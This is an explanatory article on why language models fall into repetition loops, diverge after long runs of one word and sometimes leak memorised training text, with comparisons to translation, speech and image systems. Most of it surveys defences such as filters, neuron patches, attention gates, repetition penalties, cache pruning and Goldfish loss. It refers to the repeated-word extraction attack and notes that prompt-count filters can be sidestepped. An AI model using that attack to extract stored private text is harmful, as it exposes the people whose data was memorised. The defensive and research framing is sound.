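The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating answers from two other models. This happened before the stage that used human ratings, so those ratings cannot explain the loss, although the two teacher models may have passed on a lack of variety from their own tuning. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage and then learned from a wider range of sources, so its loss is smaller partly because it regained some variety.

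Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a programming test. In creative writing, the tuned models' stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. These stories beat the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons. A repetition loop, by contrast, makes the wording less varied and the answer worse.

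Particular training examples can also make a model repeat a pattern. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. But tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the data, answers can be more varied than the human-written or other texts they should match.

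### What models write when they run out of facts

A model can also start to repeat itself because it lacks the knowledge to continue. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They gave 95 such prompts to models from the Pythia, Llama and OLMo families and classified each item in the answers as correct, invented or repeated.

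Smaller models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones invented more. This held even when the prompt did not ask for 25 items. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. When asked about people who did not exist, models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15 per cent of the items, and larger models invented over 30 per cent.

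Longer training had the same effect as greater size. Early in its training, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated facts, and later it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction tuning also generally shifted models from repetition towards invention. What Ivgi and colleagues call degenerate text falls between repetition and invention. It rephrases earlier statements or repeats a sentence with a different name or number.

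Within a single answer, the order was reversed, and models usually began with correct facts, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. In longer texts this change was gradual, as the share of distinct tokens fell. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but made models invent more facts, so an answer that looks better may contain more errors.

The "poem" exchange does not fit this order, because the repetition comes first and the model needs no facts to continue it. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for copied training text in the outputs they studied and found none. They suspect that copying depends more on inputs unlike the training data than on missing factual knowledge.

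Their definition of uncertainty also differs from entropy. A model may have no information about a person and still give a high probability to the next word of an invented biography, or to the next copy in a loop. So the result does not refute the proposal in *Retracing the Past* that high entropy precedes stored text, but lack of information alone was not enough to produce such text in these tests.

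### Prophecies from Google Translate

In July 2018, users noticed that Google Translate sometimes turned nonsense into religious English. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, translated the word "dog" repeated 19 times from Maori and got a warning about the end times and the return of Jesus. It also translated repetitions of "ag" from Somali and got references to the sons of Gershon, a family in the Old Testament. Kelleher (2018) reported the same pattern in the *Fortune* article *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*.

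Google replied that nonsense input produced nonsense output. Alexander Rush of Harvard told Motherboard that a translation system learns to produce fluent text whatever the input, so strange input can produce fluent text unrelated to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies added that languages such as Somali and Maori have few translated documents, and that Google may have trained on the Bible because it exists in so many languages.

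Google would not say whether it had used religious texts, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Some of the Somali outputs resembled particular Bible passages, but a resemblance is much weaker evidence than the 50-token match conventionally used to identify stored text. The end-times prophecy also mentioned the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, so it cannot all have come from the Bible.

Controlled experiments make the idea plausible. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of output that depart from the source text. Detached translations are fluent but unrelated to the source, such as "blood alone moves the wheel of history" for a German sentence about inspections. Oscillatory translations repeat the same phrases.

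The researchers produced both kinds by adding about 21,000 mismatched pairs to a training set of 160,000 German and English sentences:

- They paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. When the model then translated 21 German sentences that it had not seen in training, eight of the translations were exact copies of English training sentences.
- They paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones. When the model translated those 21 German sentences, 16 of the translations were repetitive.

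A model trained without the mismatched pairs did neither. The effects were weaker from English to German, with two copies and ten repetitive translations. Scores on an ordinary translation test barely changed in most cases, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

This is causal evidence that a model can produce the same English sentence for many unrelated inputs if its training data pairs that sentence with many different source sentences. Training data that consists largely of scripture might have a similar effect for a small language, but nobody outside Google could test that on Google's system.

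Memorisation also made translations easier to disrupt. Raunak and colleagues compared the 100 training sentences that their models had memorised most strongly with 100 others. They tried putting each of 30 common words in front of every sentence. For 51 of the memorised sentences, at least one of the words ruined the translation, while this happened for only one of the other sentences. The gap depended on how they measured memorisation, and with the strictest measure it was only eight memorised sentences to four others.

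Larger systems have similar problems, especially in languages with little training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested a family of models that covers 100 languages. In some translation directions, well over 10 per cent of the translations were detached or oscillatory, and the researchers traced some toxic outputs to the training data. They also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the "poem" exchange. When it failed, it instead translated into the wrong language, added extra text, or did not translate at all.

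It is less clear what happens inside a translation system at such moments. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that the source text contributed very little to detached translations, which is similar to how an instruction loses influence during a long run of "poem". But *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that the pattern of contributions across the source words was a better warning sign than their total contribution. Neither result shows that translation systems process repeated words like the start of a text. Google Translate did not repeat "dog" before it produced the prophecy, so its output was not divergence in the strict sense.

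### Repetition in speech

Speech recognisers can also produce familiar text when the input contains little information. Users have reported stock caption phrases, such as "thanks for watching", in transcripts of silence. The training data may include videos with such captions where nobody is speaking, which would resemble the mismatched translation pairs. This failure resembles the repeated-word failure only in its output.

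Repeated speech can cause a different problem, in which a speech recogniser leaves words out. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on 108 recordings that repeated an utterance a known number of times. Whisper returned nothing for 60 of them and typically transcribed only a quarter of the copies in the other 48. A recogniser without a built-in language model typically transcribed every copy, so the researchers used it for their main experiment.

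The main experiment tested text-to-speech models, which often lose count when asked to say a word many times. Repetition also makes a text longer, so Borodin and colleagues paired each repetitive text with a control of the same length. If the test sentence called a dog "very very very very very very big", the control replaced the six copies of "very" with six different words.

Length alone cannot explain the models' errors on repetitive texts. With six or more copies, the models spoke the repetitive texts exactly right 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the control texts. The errors included stopping early and getting stuck in a loop. Four models typically said a word 25 times when they had to say it 48 times, and only 17 times when they had to say it 128 times.

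The researchers then varied how often the words in a text recurred:

| Number of different words before the pattern recurs | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 47.9% |
| 4 | 73.6% |
| 8 | 93.1% |

Alternating between two words therefore helped, but about half of the problem remained. The effect was weaker than in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which almost always kept repeating two-token words. Commas, full stops and the word "and" did not help, although commas had helped language models to count. The tasks differ, since a speech model must stop after the right number of copies, while the "poem" request has no end.

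Borodin and colleagues expected the models' internal states to become more alike as the repetition continued, which would make the copies impossible to count. They measured the largest factor by which a small difference between two states could grow from one repetition to the next. A factor below 1 would mean that every such difference shrinks. They found factors between 21 and 348, so the states were not all converging on a single point.

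A large factor shows only that some differences grow, and others may still shrink. The measurement also tracks how a model's state changes as it speaks, whereas the convergence theorems of Barbero and Yona compare inputs of different lengths. The finding therefore does not contradict those theorems, but it does rule out the simplest version of the convergence explanation for these speech models.

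Other measurements suggest a partial loss of information. The models' states became more varied as the texts got longer, but less than half as fast for repetitive texts as for the controls. With up to 32 copies, a probe could still recover some information about the requested number from the late hidden states. The researchers could not establish whether the models failed to keep track of the count or failed to use it.

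### Copied images and duplicated markers

The image generator Stable Diffusion is a closer parallel because it involves both repeated tokens and copied training data. It uses a text encoder called CLIP to turn a prompt into a sequence of 77 vectors. Version 1.4 pads short prompts to that length with copies of the end-of-text marker.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether these copies matter. They collected 458 prompts that reliably made the model reproduce a particular training image, whatever the random starting point. Then they changed parts of the encoded prompt and scored the new image's similarity to the original, counting any score above 0.5 as a copy.

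| Change to the encoded prompt | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| Remove the vectors of the prompt's words | 0.42 |
| Remove the real end-of-text vector | 0.95 |
| Remove the copies that fill the unused places | 0.07 |
| Fill the unused places with exclamation marks instead | 0.14 |

The last row is the best evidence that the duplicated markers help to cause the copying. When exclamation marks replaced the duplicates, the copying nearly disappeared. The images still matched the prompt about as well as before, which suggests that the model had not simply lost information about what to draw.

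Kim and No also point out that version 2.1, which does not fill the unused places with this marker, produces almost no exact copies. That comparison is weaker because version 2.1 also has a different text encoder and its developers removed duplicates from the training data.

Despite the similarity, the mechanism is nearly the opposite of the one proposed for "poem". CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole prompt in the end-of-text vector, so extra copies of that vector strengthen the signal that points to one stored image. Repeating "poem" many times weakens the influence of the instruction, and the repeated words don't describe the text that follows.

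### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are tokens that a model almost never encounters in training. A model's vocabulary can include them because developers fix it before training, sometimes using a different collection of text. When a user asks the model to repeat a glitch token, it may print an unrelated word because it never learned to represent the token properly. The word "poem", by contrast, is common in training text, and only the long run of repetitions is unusual.

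Translation models can fail in a roughly analogous way, since one unfamiliar token can disrupt a whole output without any repetition. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a test on 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well. Inserting a marker for an unknown word sharply reduced translation quality, especially when the marker came early in the sentence. A common Romanian word in the same place did much less damage.

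### How the failures compare

| Failure | Trigger | Next-token distribution | Output | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence after a repeated word | long run of one token | almost certain, then the repeated word becomes unlikely | new text, occasionally stored text | converging hidden states and the attention-sink circuit, in some models |
| Repetition loop | repetition already in the text, or a step the model finds hard | narrower with each copy | the same token or passage | copying heads and repetition neurons |
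| Loss of variety | ordinary request to a tuned model | narrow from the first token | fluent but similar answers | tuning data and training objective |
| Fallback | request for facts the model lacks | no figures | invention, then repetition | missing knowledge |
| Detached translation | unusual input or a language with little data | no figures | unrelated or repetitive text, sometimes a training sentence | mismatched pairs and memorised sentences |
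| Stock captions | silence | no figures | familiar caption phrases | probably mismatched captions |
| Miscounted speech | repeated words | no figures | too few or too many copies | repetition itself, by an unknown mechanism |
| Copied image | short prompt linked to a stored image | none, but nearly the same image every time | training image | duplicated end-of-text vectors |
| Glitch token | token rare in training | no figures | unrelated word | probably a poorly trained token |

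The comparison between a run of "poem" and an ordinary repetition loop has the most support, because both involve copying heads. The similarity applies only to the repetition, not to the model's later departure from it. Experiments have identified causes of copying in translation and image generation, but neither is the attention-sink circuit. Glitch tokens and captions generated for silent audio only look like divergence.

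## What prevents the departure or the leak?

Developers can filter out the request before it reaches the model, change the network to affect how the model responds to a long repetition, or use decoding controls to affect which token the software picks. Changes to training can also keep the model from storing passages, so it has little to copy when it leaves the task.

### Filters and refusals

OpenAI first blocked requests to repeat a single token, then requests to repeat a phrase. According to Breitenbach and Wood, the second filter was in place by 29 January 2024, five days after they reported the gap. OpenAI also added a time limit for very long answers, such as one in which GPT-4 repeated a phrase for ten minutes.

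These filters leave the model unchanged, so they protect only the service that runs them. Breitenbach and Wood warn that organisations running open models on their own computers need their own safeguards.

Counting repeated tokens in the prompt is also not enough, because a user can write the word once and ask the model to repeat it. A service could also check the output and stop any answer that contains, say, 100 identical tokens in a row. That would end most runs before about 250 copies, when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct became unstable. But blocking repetition cannot be a complete defence, because Yona and colleagues found that the same circuit can respond to inputs that do not repeat.

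### Repairing the sink neuron

Yona and colleagues therefore tried to repair the circuit. In LLaMA-2, a sink neuron responds strongly to the first token and, by mistake, to tokens in a long run of one word. Their patch lets it respond only to the first token:

1. When the model reads the prompt, the patch records the neuron's activation at the second token. In ordinary text this is a normal, low value.
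2. It replaces the neuron's activation at every later token of the prompt with that value.
3. It does the same for each new token the model writes.

The first token can still become an attention sink, which the model needs, but the thousandth "poem" cannot use this neuron to become one.

The patch depends on the second token being ordinary. If a prompt contained only copies of one word, with no token marking the beginning of the sequence, the second copy would have the same state as the first, and the patch would spread the wrong value to every position. LLaMA models normally add a beginning-of-sequence token, but Pythia models do not.

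To check for side effects, Yona and colleagues ran three patched models on five standard tests. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
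| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

They call these changes negligible. That seems right for the LLaMA models, but all five Mistral scores fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the tests were independent, all five would fall about 3 per cent of the time, so the patch may slightly reduce Mistral's performance.

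The patch's benefit is much less certain than its drawback. Yona and colleagues show example outputs in which the patched model keeps repeating the word, but they did not measure how often models leaked training data before and after the patch. That would be difficult to measure, because if a model leaks in one run out of 1,000, 10,000 runs would produce only about ten leaks. It would be far easier to measure how often a model leaves the task, since many models do so in a third or more of attempts.

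Yona and colleagues also say that the patch does not remove the underlying weakness. The instruction still receives less attention as the run grows, whether or not the copies become sinks.

### Models without attention sinks

Some newer models do not need the first token as a place for spare attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each head a gate that can shrink its output instead:

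$$\text{gated output} = \text{output} \odot \sigma(W x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the current token's hidden state, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Every gate value lies between 0 and 1. If a head's output has length 5 and all its gate values are 0.02, only a vector of length 0.1 gets through. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as a way for a head to do almost nothing without sending its attention to a token that carries no information.

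Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. The gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and its share in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. The gated models also predicted text slightly better and trained more stably, and the gate added less than 2 per cent to the running time. They note in the conference version of the paper that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this gate.

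OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, described in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), take a different approach. Each head has a learned number $b$ that adds an extra term to the softmax:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_m}},$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$. The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by

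$$g = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}}, \qquad Z = \sum_m e^{s_m} .$$

Suppose $b$ is 4 and the text has ten tokens, each with a score of 0. Then $g$ is about 15 per cent, and the head contributes little. If one token has a score of 7 instead, $g$ rises to 95 per cent.

Both designs act as gates, but they should treat a run of one word differently. Qiu and colleagues' gate depends only on the current token's hidden state. If the whole input is copies of "poem", every copy has the same state, gate and output, so the model still cannot distinguish a thousand copies from one. In gpt-oss, $Z$ grows with the number of copies. With the numbers above, $g$ is 2 per cent for one copy, 65 per cent for a hundred and 95 per cent for a thousand. The output vector therefore gets longer as the run grows, which could help the model distinguish a long run from a single word. This follows from the formulas, but the papers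 describing the designs do not report it as a result.

Neither design stops the copies from diluting the instruction. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a gate after the attention step does not directly change the attention weights. The learned term in gpt-oss shrinks all the weights in the same proportion. With either design, attention to the copies grows relative to attention to the instruction as fast as in an ordinary model.

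Calling these models sink-free also oversimplifies them. Some layers of gpt-oss attend only to a window of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) explains that a first token outside the window gets no attention because the head cannot attend to it, so the missing attention does not show that the model has stopped treating the token as special. The paper also reports that Qwen3.6, a later Qwen model, repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states.

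In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained four models of about a million parameters each, and gating did not reproduce its published effect. Models that small are weak evidence of what happens at 15 billion parameters. They also cite a more useful result from the original gating experiments, which shows that a design can reduce one part of the mechanism and leave the other. When all heads shared one gate, massive activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1 per cent of the attention.

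It is unclear whether anyone has tested Qwen3-Next or gpt-oss for divergence. Rizwan and colleagues propose four measurements for models of this kind, covering sinks, massive activations and recall from long texts, but none tests how a model handles repeated words. Finding low attention to the first token cannot replace such a test, because OPT 1.3B often left the task even though its design does not suit the LLaMA-2 circuit.

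### Repetition penalties

Decoding controls help a model stop repeating itself, but a user who asks for "poem" forever wants the repetition to continue.

A repetition penalty subtracts an amount $d$ from the score of any token that has already appeared, before the software turns the model's scores into probabilities. This divides the token's odds by $e^d$. Suppose "poem" has a probability of 0.999 at every step before the penalty, or odds of 999 to 1, and no other token has a penalty. The table compares a fixed penalty of 3 with one that grows by 0.1 for every copy.

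| Copies so far | Fixed penalty of 3 | Penalty of 0.1 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 87.1% |
| 70 | 98.0% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 4.3% |

Under top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, the fixed penalty has no effect here because the probability of "poem" stays above 0.9, so it remains the only permitted token. The growing penalty allows other tokens from the 48th copy onward and has almost ruled out "poem" by the 100th. It would break a loop, but it would also keep a model from finishing when a user had asked for 200 copies.

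Chen and Wang prove that, in general, a penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which a loop locks. For example, a penalty of 3 raises it from $p = 0.9$ to 0.9945. They also prove that a penalty that keeps growing eventually ends the loop, provided that unused tokens keep some minimum probability.

In ten of eleven models tested, a fixed penalty of 1 left 77 to 100 per cent of the repeated passages locked. A penalty that grew each time a word was used left none locked by the end, but it also discouraged words that an answer needs to reuse. When a Llama model was asked for structured lists and tables, even a growth rate of 0.1 cut the share of requested items it produced from 66.1 to 43.3 per cent. Some software counts only the last 64 tokens, which limits how large a growing penalty can get.

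A more selective method called DRY penalises a token that would extend a copied sequence, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. After seven consecutive copies of "poem", the standard settings give a penalty of 7.5, which lowers a 99.9 per cent probability of another "poem" to about 36 per cent.

DRY ignores matches that cross a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, in order to protect formatting. Chen and Wang found that this limits the penalty for loops made of short pieces, such as table rows or lines of dialogue. Across six models, all 199 loops that persisted under DRY had at most seven tokens between such marks.

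DRY has large side effects. Chen and Wang tested two models on tasks that required exact repetition, such as copying a sentence five or eight times. DRY reduced the success rate from 95 to 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91 to 12 per cent in Qwen3-4B. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because a derivation has to reuse its expressions.

They then replaced DRY's penalty on long matches with one based on how many times the same continuation had already occurred. Mathematics scores returned to normal, and only one of 1,800 structured answers looped until it reached the length limit. On a stricter copying test, the two models completed 76 and 62 of 160 tasks with the new penalty, compared with 29 and 17 under DRY and 126 and 120 with no penalty. The software still cannot distinguish an unwanted loop from repetition the user requested, because it detects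 only that the text repeats.

Some penalties divide a token's score instead of subtracting from it. Lazaridis and colleagues found that setting this type of penalty to 1.30 ruined code from one of the Gemma 4 models. In 22 of 30 attempts at a program, the model wrote until it reached the length limit, and its syntax got steadily worse. It invented a name similar to a command's because it had already used the correct one. Its refusals changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A setting of 1.15 did not affect the code.

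### Editing neurons and pruning the cache

Lazaridis and colleagues edited the model itself to avoid these side effects. They reversed the sign of one neuron's output in the smallest Gemma 4 model, which removed all 13 loops in the 128 answers they had used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, because the edit fixed five loops and caused three others. The number of answers that ended naturally also fell, from 90 to 81.

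An edit that changed two neurons left one loop in the new answers, but its lists covered less of what the prompts asked for. Removing a loop does not give the model the fact it was missing, and in the two largest models, edits often replaced exact loops with endless attempts at self-correction when the researchers allowed longer answers.

Training against loops had a similar limit. Lazaridis and colleagues used Antidoom, a method that trains a model to prefer other tokens where a loop begins. It removed every detected loop from 400 answers by a Qwen model, but 113 of the 181 answers that had looped before still ran to the length limit.

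*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model can attend to. To save time, the software keeps the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache. LoopGuard checks for signs of a loop, such as low variety and a long streak of near-certain predictions. When they persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and a few recent tokens.

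On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5 to 100 per cent of answers with an ordinary cache and in 1.3 to 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard. On a test of questions about long documents, the score was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache, so the deletions did not visibly harm performance there. The researchers tested models of only 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on prompts designed to cause loops. They also note that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats an idea in new words.

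Cache pruning, unlike a penalty, might also help with the "poem" request. In the earlier dilution example, the instruction had 80 per cent of the attention after 50 copies and 45 per cent after 250. Deleting 200 copies would bring its share back to 80 per cent, if LoopGuard kept the instruction. The model might then continue repeating the word as asked. The LoopGuard experiments measured escape from loops, so they do not show whether this would work.

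### Removing the stored text

All the remedies so far leave the stored text in the model. The simplest way to reduce it is to delete duplicate documents before training, but the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data copied slightly more than the originals. Deleting duplicate documents does not remove a licence that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages.

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced Goldfish loss, a training method that keeps a model from learning selected tokens. The developers of *Apertus* used it to train their models. When a model trained this way begins to reproduce a passage, it has to guess the tokens it didn't learn, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original wording.

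Goldfish loss must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it skipped a random 2 per cent each time, the model would still learn any given token about 125 times over 128 appearances. The method therefore uses the preceding tokens to determine whether to skip the next one, so an exact copy of the passage always has the same gaps.

Xu and colleagues, who studied recall of old books, tested Goldfish loss with 2 per cent of tokens skipped. They scored each output by how much of the original wording it contained in the right order, with 1 for a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, most passages scored above 0.95 in the normal 8-billion-parameter model, while scores stayed below 0.4 with Goldfish loss. The method did not lower scores on ordinary ability tests.

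*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested a more aggressive version at larger scale, skipping half the tokens while continuing to train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages. Exact recall fell to about the level for pages outside that training. It rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because the model had already learned some of the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during its original training.

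*Apertus* used Goldfish loss from the start of training, on 15 trillion tokens, and found no verbatim memorisation of book extracts at up to 128 exposures. The 70-billion-parameter model's longest exact match in a 500-token continuation averaged about six tokens for extracts it had seen 128 times and five for extracts it had never seen.

When the software always picked the most likely token, the model often produced repetitive text, which would lower its score even if it had stored the extract. The developers therefore repeated the test with top-p sampling. The output became almost as varied as the books, and the matches stayed just as short.

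The models still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 extracts closely, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. These texts appear on many websites with small differences in line breaks or spacing. Each difference changes which tokens the method skips, so the model can learn from one version what it missed in another.

Because of this weakness, Goldfish loss may not protect the licences and terms of service that ChatGPT copied very well, since they also exist in many slightly different versions. These texts are rarely private, but the same weakness could expose a telephone number that appears on several pages after different text. This is one reason why developers also filter personal information out of the training data, as the Apertus team did.

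Goldfish loss does not prevent divergence, because it leaves the attention mechanism unchanged. But a model that has stored no private passages cannot leak any, however often it diverges. The user still gets a wrong answer, and the text may include invented personal details that look real.
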